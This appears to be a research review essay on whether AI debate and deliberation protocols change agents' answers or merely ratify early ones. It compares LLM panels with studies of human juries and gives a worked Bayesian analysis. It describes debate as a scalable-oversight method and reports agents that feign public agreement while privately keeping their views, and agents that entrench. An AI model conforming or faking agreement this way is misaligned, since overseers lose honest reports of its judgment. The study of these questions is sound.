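# Whether AI debate and deliberation change minds or only ratify early verdicts

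## What AI debate and deliberation protocols are

A deliberation protocol is a fixed procedure in which one or more language models (programs trained to continue text) work through a question in writing before giving a final answer. Researchers call each running copy of a model, with its own instructions and conversation history, an "agent". The protocols fall into three groups. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, and a vote usually decides the final answer. In judged debate, two agents argue for opposing answers, and a human or model judge chooses between them. In self-deliberation, a single model reasons at length or reviews its own draft.

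*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of "debate". Its own definition includes panels that vote and panels with a judge, but excludes a single agent reflecting on its own work. These three setups are worth distinguishing because a different party might change its mind in each: the voters, the judge or the single agent.

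### Some technical basics

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This process is called sampling, and it means the same model can give two different answers to the same question. Without this variation, copies of one model would have little to debate. But it also makes persuasion harder to study, because an agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's response might have changed it anyway if asked again.

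A chain of thought is the text a model writes as its reasoning before its final answer. Other participants may or may not see it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had each debater write private reasoning first and showed the judge only the argument that followed.

Stated confidence is the number a participant gives when asked how sure it is. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) collected probabilities from its judges, so that a judge who had learned little from a debate could report low confidence. Probabilities also show changes that a verdict alone would not, such as a judge going from 55% to 75% without switching sides. A model's stated confidence can be unreliable. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) asked copies of ChatGPT how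 confident they were, and the copies reported high confidence even on facts where they contradicted one another.

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice benchmarks, which are large sets of exam questions with an answer key. MMLU covers dozens of school and university subjects, with four options per question. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options, which makes lucky guesses rarer. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search. Multiple choice suits research on changes of mind because a program can compare the letter an agent picks before a discussion with the one it picks afterwards.

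### One question through three procedures

Du and colleagues print a question from MMLU that is a useful example. Each face of a cube has a positive integer on it, and each corner has the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the six integers add up to: (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 or (D) 31? If the pairs of opposite faces are a and b, c and d, and e and f, the eight products add up to (a+b)(c+d)(e+f), because every corner takes one number from each pair. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, the three sums must be 7, 11 and 13, so the total is 31, which is answer D.

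In multi-agent debate, three agents first receive only the question. Each writes its reasoning and picks a letter. The software then pastes the other agents' full replies into each agent's next prompt and asks it to treat them as advice and give an updated answer. The designer chooses how many times to repeat this, and the most common final letter becomes the group's answer. Du and colleagues found that prompts which encouraged agents to hold on to their own solutions produced longer debates and better final answers.

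Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalize the procedure in *Debate or Vote*. Agent i draws a first answer y(i,0) from its own distribution over answers to the question x. In round t it sees the set R(i,t) of answers that it and its neighbours gave in round t−1, and produces y(i,t) = D(x; R(i,t)), where D is one round of debate. After T rounds, a voting rule combines the agents' last answers into one. If T is zero, the agents vote without seeing each other's answers, and Choi and colleagues report that such a vote accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate.

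In the printed run on the cube question, the three agents first answer A, C and D, and after one exchange they all answer D. There was no initial majority to follow, but the two agents that switched may have followed the factorisation, copied a peer that sounded sure, or solved the problem again and got it right the second time. The illustration omits the reasoning, so readers can't tell which happened.

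In judged debate, Kenton and colleagues narrow each question to the correct option and one wrong option picked at random, say 31 and 18. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are assigned to defend 31 and 18 respectively. They argue for three rounds, and each can read the transcript so far. The judge then reads the whole transcript and chooses an answer. On a question like this one, the judge starts with the same information as the debaters. In other versions, only the debaters can read a long article, and they quote from it while a program checks that the quotations are real. Bob must defend 18 whatever his model would have answered alone, so his persistence is not evidence that the model is unwilling to change its answer. Whether a debate changes minds therefore has to be measured by whether the judge's answer changes.

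Self-deliberation needs only one agent. It reads the cube question, writes a chain of thought and settles on, say, A. A second prompt then shows the agent its own answer and asks for a critique and a final answer. The agent receives no outside information, so any improvement must come from further work on the same material. Du and colleagues tested this method, which they called reflection, with the ChatGPT model of March 2023. Accuracy on six-number arithmetic rose from 67.0% to 72.1%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 57.7%. Each test had a hundred questions, so the margins of error are wide, but the fall suggests that a second look can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. Later models trained to write long chains of thought do much of this reviewing unprompted, within a single reply.

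### Answering at once and answering in turn

Agents can answer simultaneously or in sequence, formats that *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) labelled "simultaneous-talk" and "one-by-one". In the simultaneous format, agents write their replies for each round without seeing one another's replies from that round. In the sequential format, agents speak in a set order, and each reads everything said before its turn. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 47.0% were simultaneous, 42.4% were sequential and 8.0% mixed the two.

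*When Order Matters* (2026) describes a sequential debate in which three agents each speak once per round for four rounds. Only the first of the twelve statements is independent. If the first agent answers A to the cube question, the second reads that answer before writing its own, so nobody learns what it would have said alone. A simultaneous first round, by contrast, records every agent's early verdict.

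The formats also differ in when they stop. In the simultaneous version used in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models give verdicts on moral dilemmas, and the exchange ends when they agree or after four rounds, so a panel that agrees at the outset never deliberates.

Judged debates can also use simultaneous or sequential turns. With simultaneous turns, Alice and Bob see only the arguments from earlier rounds, while with sequential turns Bob also sees the argument Alice has just made. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, an Anthropic research note, describes debates in which the debaters never saw each other's arguments. Each wrote an opening statement against an imagined opponent, because earlier models had failed to engage with a real one.

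### Where the procedures came from and what people use them for

Judged debate, the older idea, began as an AI safety proposal. People train AI systems by rating their behaviour, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI safety via debate* that this fails when the behaviour is too complicated for a person to rate. They proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question and state an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

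The game of Go shows why a weak judge might be enough. A novice cannot tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two strong players finish the game. Irving and colleagues formalized this intuition using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge limited to quick checks can handle the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify, by inspecting a proposed answer. The same judge can handle PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE includes perfect play in long games. In their only experiment, a modest one, an image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

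Judged debate is still meant mainly for overseeing systems more capable than their judge. Researchers cannot yet test this use directly because nobody knows the correct answers to questions beyond human reach. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual substitute, in which a judge who has not read a story answers questions about it after hearing two debaters who have. It also reports that the encouraging results come largely from that one task.

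Multi-agent debate had the more everyday aim of getting better answers out of existing models. Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate for two rounds, and accuracy rose from the 67.0% that one copy achieved alone to 81.8% on arithmetic, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer but the group finished with the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have produced.

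A third use is grading other models' work. Chan and colleagues had two agents discuss which of two chatbot replies was better, and compared the outcome with human verdicts on 80 open-ended questions. Discussion raised agreement with the humans from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4, a gain of only two questions in GPT-4's case.

### Updating or ratification

All these uses assume that the exchange affects the outcome. One account of what happens in it is updating, in which participants consider evidence and arguments and change their positions when the content gives them reason to. The other is ratification, in which the conclusion is settled before the discussion or soon after it starts, and participants then defend it, embellish it or bring the remaining participants into agreement. The transcripts can look much alike, but under ratification the verdict would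 have been the same whatever arguments anyone had made.

When Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, they asked whether any argument would move a human judge who already believed a false opening statement, and they listed this first among their reasons to doubt that debate would work. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) raises the same doubt about groups of models, which might keep their initial positions and only appear to deliberate. Ersoz had twelve agents replay the jury-room film *12 Angry Men*, in which one dissenter gradually wins over the other eleven jurors. Seventeen of eighteen runs ended without a unanimous verdict, and the GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per run. The study had only three runs per condition. Its prompts also gave each juror a personality, a set of biases and, in most runs, an opening vote, so some of the jurors' reluctance to change their votes may come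 from playing their assigned roles.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority position groups of agents reached on an issue usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, even when the agents had started from different evidence and positions. This suggests a subtler kind of ratification but doesn't prove it, because a model that reasons well alone and a group that reasons well together should also tend to agree.

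### Why compare AI groups with juries

Juries are the human groups whose deliberation researchers have studied most closely under comparable conditions. Jurors hear the same evidence, form private leanings, discuss the case and return a joint verdict, which is nearly the sequence of a multi-agent debate with independent first answers. Bornstein and Greene, in *Jury Decision Making*, describe a process in which individuals perceive, interpret and remember the evidence, and then a group process acts on what each juror brings. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of real or simulated jury deliberation published between 1955 and 1999. Juries usually reach the verdict their first majority favored, which is one of the best-known findings about them, so an AI group that does the same is not for that reason alone deliberating worse than people do.

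Judged debate resembles the arguments at a trial. The debaters are like lawyers with assigned sides, and the judge is like a juror listening to them. Irving and colleagues drew this analogy and thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. They also noted that, unlike lawyers, debaters in their version don't have to defend a side they think is wrong.

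The comparison with jurors is limited, mainly because jurors are different people with different experience. They also remember different parts of the trial, so one juror can supply a fact that another missed. Agents usually all see the full text of the question, and 81.5% of the designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues ran debates among copies of a single model. Such copies share the same knowledge and blind spots, so their answers differ mostly because of random sampling. Designers try to compensate by assigning the agents different roles. Chan and colleagues found that when all their agents had the same role description, discussion brought no real improvement over a single agent.

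In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI groups directly. They used 500 text chats in which small groups of people worked on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and gave similar puzzles to groups of three agents built from modestly sized open models. After discussion, both human and AI groups beat their members' average starting score more often than they beat their best member's starting score. But the AI groups followed majorities more, settled earlier, and more often failed to mention a choice that only one member had made. The agents could speak and leave in the same ways as the people, yet AI groups averaged between 5 and 13 turns, while human groups averaged 28. The people were solving a puzzle in a chat window rather than deliberating after a trial.

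## What counts as changing a mind

The number of agents that give a different answer after a debate is a poor measure of whether the debate changed any minds. An agent can change its answer for no reason, or keep the same answer even though its belief has changed.

Belief here means how strongly a participant favours each possible answer, written as probabilities that add up to 1. Updating is a change in those probabilities caused by the content of evidence or argument. A flip is any change in the stated answer between two points, whatever its cause. On the cube question, an agent that goes from 55% to 90% on D has updated, even though its answer is still D. A flip can also happen without an update, as when an agent picks A on one call and D on the next only because the software sampled differently.

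Conformity is moving to an answer because others hold it, without regard to their reasons. Inertia is keeping an answer because one has already given it. Rationalization is starting from a conclusion and looking for arguments that support it, so unlike plain inertia, it can produce a new argument in every round, even a correct one. All three can lead to the right answer, as when an agent conforms to a correct majority.

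Conformity is hard to separate from updating because other participants' answers are themselves evidence. If peers are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, an agent that learns that four of them chose D should move towards D before reading any of their reasoning. The distinction is still useful because agents that only follow one another's answers add no information to the opening votes. Copies of one model also share many of their errors, so agreement among four copies is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated models.

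Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these distinctions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered MMLU-Pro questions, and whenever they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its own first answer. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other agents' answers, and in the last it saw their answers and their reasoning. In 1,923 of 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone. In another 960, it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's after seeing only the answers, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In another 487, it kept its answer in both of those conditions and adopted a peer's only when it could also read the reasoning. These 487 cases are the best candidates for updating, but in 166 of them the agent went from a right answer to a wrong one, and in only 146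 did it go from wrong to right.

### The counterfactual criterion

In the essay *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp are imperfect evidence of which box it is in. The boxes' owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign in B's favour. A curious inquirer first lists all the signs, then weighs them and writes at the bottom that B has an 85% chance. The two sheets may look alike, but different signs would have changed only the inquirer's last line.

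We can say that deliberation updated a conclusion if different evidence or arguments would have led to a different one. Researchers can't rerun a discussion with people in the same state of mind, so they compare similar groups. They can get much closer to a true rerun with language models by giving an agent the same question and history many times, with the original arguments E in half the runs and altered arguments E′ in the other half. They then compare P(answer | E) with P(answer | E′). This takes many runs because a single pair of answers might differ by chance. If the agent is only ratifying an early verdict, the two probabilities are equal, no matter how strongly E′ supports a different answer.

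Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of what makes something a person's reason for holding a belief. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) describes one account on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses cases that challenge simple accounts of this kind, and several of these cases matter for debate experiments.

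An agent that has read two sound arguments for answer D may keep that answer when either argument is removed, because the other is enough to support it. An experimenter who deletes one argument at a time will then see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both, or replacing both with a case for another answer, avoids this mistake.

In another case, from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills his tea and scalds his leg, and so believes that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is no evidence for it. Likewise, an agent in a debate might change its answer because a reply is long or sounds confident. Rewriting the reply would then change the answer, and someone applying the criterion carelessly would count that as updating. A fair test changes what the argument establishes while keeping length and tone as constant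 as possible.

The encyclopedia also retells Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer who believes that a client is innocent of murder because the cards indicate it. The lawyer later finds a complicated but correct argument for the client's innocence, though the crime is so gruesome that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because only the cards caused the lawyer's belief. A model that guesses D and then writes out a correct factorisation is much like the lawyer. By the counterfactual criterion, the factorisation did not update the model's answer, which is consistent with Goldman's view. But a peer who reads the factorisation can treat this rationalization as evidence and update on it.

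### Hard cases

An agent that keeps its answer and rightly grows more confident has updated, even though counting changed answers would miss it. But an agent whose confidence rises after every argument, good or bad, is entrenching itself. An agent can also update its reasons without changing its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), recent models debated survey questions such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. In one exchange, two agents completely rejected the idea, but one challenged the other's claim that university is a fundamental right. The other conceded the point and rewrote its reasons but kept its answer.

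An agent whose answer flips because of sampling randomness has not changed its mind. Hao and colleagues put each question from a GPQA test set to GPT-4o in three identical, separate calls, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When shown a previous answer, the model changed it 8.8% of the time if asked to answer again and 16.7% of the time if told to reconsider. This small difference in wording roughly doubled the flips without adding any information about the question. Some of the 487 apparent updates described above are probably noise too, since each agent had only one try per condition. Researchers can estimate how many flips in a large set exceed the noise, but they can't tell from a single flip what caused it.

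Agents can also agree in public but not in private. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents national identities and asked for their opinions on international relations privately, then in a five-agent debate, then privately again. Of the agents that started out alone against the other four, 46.5% ended with their original opinion. Yet these agents had voiced a different view during the debate about 43% of the time. Their public change was conformity, and their private answers show no sign of updating. The agents' private beliefs may not have been steady, though, since 15.6% of final private opinions across the debates matched neither the agent's own first answer nor anything that any agent had said. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an old model, and a stronger one may hold an assigned identity better.

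An agent that settles early because the question is easy looks just like one that has closed its mind, since both start and finish with the same answer. Changing the facts is a better way to tell them apart than offering bad arguments for 18, which a good reasoner ought to resist. If the corner numbers on the cube add up to 105 instead of 1001, the three sums become 3, 5 and 7, and the right total becomes 15. An agent that now answers 15 was following the evidence and settled early because it had already solved the problem, while one that still answers 31 was not following the evidence. For the same reason, experiments on easy questions reveal little about whether deliberation changes minds. Questions are more useful when the first answers are uncertain and someone has something new to add.

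The last case is the debater with an assigned side, such as Bob, who had to defend 18. Bob is what Yudkowsky calls a clever arguer. His conclusion is no evidence about the question, but his arguments can be. If a capable debater's best case for 18 is weak, that is some evidence against 18. Here the criterion is whether the judge would have reached a different verdict if the debaters had found different arguments.

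### How much a belief should move

The counterfactual criterion shows whether a belief responds to evidence, but not whether it responds by the right amount. The usual standard for that is Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4. It is about to receive a signal, such as a document, the result of a calculation or the opinion of a fairly reliable colleague. The signal points to the correct answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is.

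The signal points to A if A is true and the signal is right, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or if B is true and the signal is wrong, which has probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total is 0.56, so the agent's belief in A should rise to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. The signal points to B with probability 0.44, and belief in A should then fall to (0.6 × 0.2) / 0.44, or about 0.27.

Before the signal arrives, the average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6, the same as the agent's starting belief. This equality holds in general. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives it from the identity P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E). An agent that expected to be more confident in A tomorrow would already have reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value,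 given everything known so far, equals its current value.

The essay illustrates a violation with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how courts condemned accused witches. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, since witches supposedly pretend to be good. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. A belief in guilt that rises whatever the court observes can't be a response to the observations, so these trials are a clear example of ratification.

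The same standard applies to a model reasoning alone. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property over a language model's own successive answers. As earlier answers accumulate in the model's context, the expected change in its probabilities for the possible answers should be zero. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues use violations of this property to define belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean. Their score measures how well a starting belief predicts the later change.

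The martingale property requires only that the average change be zero, so a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. In the example, belief in A is somewhat more likely to rise than to fall (56% against 44%), but the falls are larger. With a stronger starting belief, even a perfect Bayesian may never change its answer. An agent that begins at 0.9 should move to about 0.97 if the signal favours A and to about 0.69 if it favours B, so it answers A in both cases. A group that usually keeps its initial answer may therefore be updating correctly, and checking this requires its probabilities as well as its answers.

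### Two senses of drift

An observer who already knows the right answer expects the agent's belief in it to rise. If A is true, the signal will point to A 80% of the time, so the observer expects the agent's belief in A to rise from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273, or about 0.74. If B is true, the observer expects the agent's belief in B to rise from 0.4 to about 0.61. Weighted by the agent's own starting probabilities, average belief in the truth rises from 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 to about 0.69.

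Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove the general rule that someone who knows the true state expects a Bayesian's belief in it to rise, unless the signal is completely uninformative about it. This happens because signals that favour an answer turn up more often when that answer is true. *The Principle of Predicted Improvement* (2019) states the averaged version, with a proof by Mark Sellke. The agent can accept both results without contradiction because it expects to get closer to the truth but doesn't know which direction that is.

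Researchers applying the rule should score belief in the exact answer rather than in a broader category that contains it. An example from Hart and Rinott shows why. Three states are equally likely, so an agent's belief in "the second or the third" starts at 0.667. An observer who knows that the third is true expects this belief to fall slightly, to about 0.657.

Whether an absence of drift is good therefore depends on which belief is measured. Belief in a fixed claim, such as "this defendant is guilty" or "this paper will be accepted", should not move in a direction that could be predicted from where it started. But belief in whichever answer the answer key marks as correct should rise on average. If it doesn't, the discussion supplied no useful information or the participants didn't use it. Choi and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model of multi-agent debate, an agent's expected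 belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. They call this a martingale too, but here it means that participants learn nothing from the debate on average.

Another test of learning compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p over time. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty falls from 0.24 to an average of about 0.156 after the signal, and the difference of 0.084 equals the average squared change. An agent that keeps changing its beliefs back and forth without becoming more certain is probably overreacting or noisy, while one that becomes very sure with little movement may be favouring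 what it already believed. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

### Three things called a model's belief

The calculations above assume that an agent has a probability for each answer. Researchers cannot simply look this probability up in a language model, and they use "belief" to mean at least three different things.

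The most accessible evidence of a changed mind is what the model says during the discussion: its answer, its stated confidence and whether it claims to agree. He et al. study beliefs in this sense. They have a second model read each step of the reasoning and rate how strongly it favours a conclusion, partly because users and other agents see only the words. But stated agreement can vary widely with the agents' instructions. In Qian's debates, agents told to look for common ground labelled between 71% and 96% of their replies "strongly agree", depending on the models involved, compared with 10% to 19% for agents told to test each other's positions hard. Yet in every setup more than 90% of the final answers were the same as the initial ones. Statements made in a discussion show what the other participants had to respond to, but they are weak evidence that the speaker would stand by them elsewhere.

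A second approach is to ask the model in a separate call that the other agents never see. A debate doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so a new call without the transcript only measures the answer it would have given anyway. With the transcript included, repeated calls show how likely each answer has become, without any instruction to be polite or combative. If the transcript contains the agent's own earlier statements, the model may still stick to them. Where a model's developers allow it, researchers can read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. Qian did this for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, and found that the option an agent had already chosen stayed close to certain even after a peer objected. But when Qian asked Qwen to rate its own earlier written position after reading either a peer's objection or neutral filler of about the same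 length, the objection lowered its most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Qian cautions that such figures describe a model's next answer in a particular context, not an internal belief.

The third sense is whatever researchers can read from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from these numbers. If the probe succeeds before the model has written any reasoning, the answer was probably at least partly settled by then. But a probe may also pick up information that the model never uses, or track the majority's answer instead of the model's own. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the internal activity and checking whether the answer changes with it. He and colleagues call the measurement of internal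 belief an open research problem and avoid relying on it. Outside researchers can also study internal activity only in models whose weights are public, so for GPT-4o and other closed models they have to work from what the model says and how it answers when they ask again.

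## First votes and final verdicts in human juries

In most American courts, researchers can't listen to a jury deliberate. *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (Diamond, 2006) traces this restriction to the 1950s, when a University of Chicago team led by the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel recorded several civil juries. A judicial conference heard one of the tapes, and the uproar led to legislation that forbids recording federal juries for any purpose, including research.

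Kalven and Zeisel therefore had to rely on jurors' memories. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials about the first ballot and the final decision to work out how each jury had initially divided. As Devine and colleagues recount, their book *The American Jury* (1966) reported that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time.

Kalven and Zeisel concluded from this that deliberation works like the chemical that develops exposed film: "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined" (quoted in Waters and Hans, 2009, *A Jury of One*). On this view, the trial can matter a great deal, because it exposes the film, but the jurors' discussion only ratifies the result.

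According to a more cautious passage in the book, the minority eventually wins over the majority in roughly one case in ten, and these cases may be especially important. Justice William Douglas quoted the passage in a 1972 Supreme Court dissent to argue that a jury should have to keep talking until everyone agrees.

### From predicting the verdict to dismissing deliberation

The argument that deliberation does nothing depends on four premises:

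1. The side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always wins.
2. The first ballot records what jurors thought before they discussed the case.
3. A discussion that responded to evidence and argument would overturn first majorities much more often than one time in ten.
4. If the jury returns the verdict its first majority wanted, the discussion made no difference.

There is good evidence that first majorities usually win, but the other premises are weaker. A simple calculation shows how weak the third one is. Suppose every case has a right verdict, and each of twelve jurors independently leans towards it with probability 0.7 when deliberation starts. Suppose also that deliberation always brings the jury to the right verdict, however the first vote went. The verdict then matches the first majority whenever that majority was right.

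The probability that exactly k jurors lean the right way is C(12, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(12−k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from twelve. Adding the terms for seven to twelve jurors gives a 0.882 probability that a majority starts out right. The probability of a 6–6 split is 0.079, and the probability of an initial wrong majority is 0.039. Among juries that start with a majority, the verdict therefore matches it in 0.882 / (0.882 + 0.039), or about 96% of cases. Someone who saw only the votes might conclude that the discussion was a formality, even though this example assumes that it corrects every mistake.

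The result depends on how good the jurors' first impressions are:

| Chance that each juror leans the right way | Right majority at first, per 1,000 juries | Wrong majority at first | Split 6–6 | Verdict matches first majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 665 | 158 | 177 | 81% |
| 0.65 | 787 | 85 | 128 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 882 | 39 | 79 | 96% |

If jurors initially lean toward the correct verdict 65% of the time, perfect deliberation produces a match rate of 90%, about what Kalven and Zeisel found. Juries that followed the initial majority nine times in ten and reversed it at random otherwise would produce the same rate, so the match rate alone can't distinguish the two kinds of jury. Researchers would also need to know whether the reversals tended to correct mistakes, but the correct verdict in a real trial is rarely known.

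The calculation assumes that jurors make mistakes independently, but twelve people who hear the same convincing liar may all lean toward the wrong verdict. First majorities would then be wrong more often than in the table, and a perfect jury would have to overturn more of them. So a high match rate could still count against deliberation in trials where there was reason to think most jurors had been misled.

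First votes and verdicts should also match simply because both depend on the evidence, just as a model answering alone and a group of agents may agree because both reason well. In Kalven and Zeisel's survey, trial judges would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of trials, even though they took no part in the deliberations.

The last premise leaves out the minority. If a jury starts at 8–4 for conviction and ends at 12–0, four jurors have changed their votes. The other jurors' arguments may have convinced them (updating), or they may have given in to pressure from the majority (conformity). Both lead to the same verdict, so comparing first majorities with verdicts can't show which occurred.

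### What happens before the first ballot

Kalven and Zeisel treated the first ballot as a record of the opinions that jurors brought into the room. Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay tested this in 1995 by telephone interviews with 142 people who had served on felony juries in Fayette County, Kentucky. First ballots again predicted verdicts well. But according to *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, the interviews also showed that jurors typically had some discussion before the first ballot, which gave them a chance to influence one another before they voted.

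A much larger study had similar results. In 2000 and 2001, the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation that serves US state courts, surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers in 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Hans and colleagues report that only about two in ten jurors remembered a vote at the very start of deliberation. Another four in ten placed the first vote early in the discussion, and four in ten in the middle or later.

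A ballot taken halfway through a discussion isn't an early verdict in the sense needed here. If argument has already persuaded three jurors to switch sides, counting their new votes as starting positions hides the discussion's effect. Three jurors who gave in to a loud majority before the vote would also look as though they had agreed all along. Talk before the ballot therefore makes the match between first votes and verdicts harder to interpret, but this doesn't show that the talk was any good. Multi-agent debates with a simultaneous first round avoid this difficulty.

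The timing of the first vote is hard to establish from juror interviews. Diamond asks whether it counts as a vote if six of twelve jurors vote and then someone raises a question that takes an hour to settle. In another of her examples, a foreperson asks whether everyone agrees that the defendant was speeding, several jurors nod, and the group moves on. Jurors had no reason to keep track of such things, so any figure for first ballots involves some guesswork.

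### What jurors reported about their own opinions

Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2004), in *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, analysed about 3,000 of the jurors in the National Center's data and found that the strength of the evidence predicted first votes in all four places. They measured strength by the judge's rating of the evidence, which the verdict can't have influenced because the judge hadn't yet learned it. Jurors who found police testimony hard to believe were also more likely to vote for acquittal.

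Opinions about the law mattered too, though not everywhere. Of the jurors who thought the law in their case was fair, 58% first voted guilty, compared with 38% of those who thought it unfair. But the jurors filled in their questionnaires after the trial, so some who had voted to acquit may have described the law as unfair or the police as unconvincing to rationalize their vote.

In Washington drug cases with minority defendants, African-American jurors were less likely than white jurors to vote guilty on the first ballot, but not on the final one. Some jurors therefore changed their votes during deliberation. They may have been persuaded, in either direction, or gone along with the larger group, and the questionnaires don't show which.

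Waters and Hans used the same survey to trace jurors' opinions through the trial. Only 9% of jurors said they began to lean towards one side during the opening statements. Most, 53%, began to lean while hearing evidence, usually the prosecution's. Another 20% had no leaning until they deliberated, so they had no private verdict for the discussion to ratify.

Most jurors (62%) also said they had changed their minds at least once about which way they were leaning. The most common time was deliberation, when 24% changed, followed by the prosecution's evidence, when 18% did. *Jury Research in America*, an early review, had stated that most jurors do not change their opinions in the jury room. The newer figures are consistent with that, since about three-quarters of jurors reported no change during deliberation. But the quarter who did change average about three people on a jury of twelve.

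Civil jurors seem even more open to persuasion. Waters and Hans describe an earlier Arizona survey of 1,385 jurors in 172 civil trials, in which 46% said they made up their minds during deliberation, far more than at any other stage. More educated jurors began to lean sooner, but they also changed their minds more often and settled later, so an early leaning was weak evidence of a closed mind. The felony survey has no equivalent figure because its advisers, worried that the answers might be used to challenge verdicts, recommended against asking criminal jurors when they had decided.

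Despite these shifts by individual jurors, juries mostly reached the verdict that their first majority favored. In Hans and colleagues' count, 11 of the 89 juries with a strong first majority for conviction acquitted, and 3 of the 71 with a strong first majority for acquittal convicted. Waters and Hans, who describe a strong majority as at least eight of twelve jurors, report that 89% of the conviction majorities and 87% of the acquittal majorities got their verdict. These percentages don't quite fit the counts, but in both accounts a strong majority got its verdict roughly nine times in ten.

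About 9% of strong majorities lost outright. In the model where each juror has a 0.7 probability of being right, only 1.3% of majorities of eight or more start out wrong, so perfect deliberation would reverse only 1.3% of them. Real jurors may share more of their errors than the model allows, or be less accurate to begin with. Some of the reversals may also have been mistakes.

### Jurors who would have decided otherwise alone

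The survey also asked each juror what the verdict would have been "if it were entirely up to you as a one-person jury". In 38% of juries, at least one member gave a different answer from the verdict the jury had mostly reached. Other ways of comparing the answers raise the figure to 46% or 54%. According to the article's abstract, over a third of jurors would privately have voted against their jury's decision, but its tables list 351 such jurors out of 3,497, or about 10%. The abstract's figure fits the share of juries that had at least one such juror.

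Of these 351 dissenters, 82 held out and helped to produce a hung jury, one that can't agree on a verdict. The other 269, about three-quarters, went along with a verdict they said they would not have chosen, which at first sight looks like a clear case of conformity.

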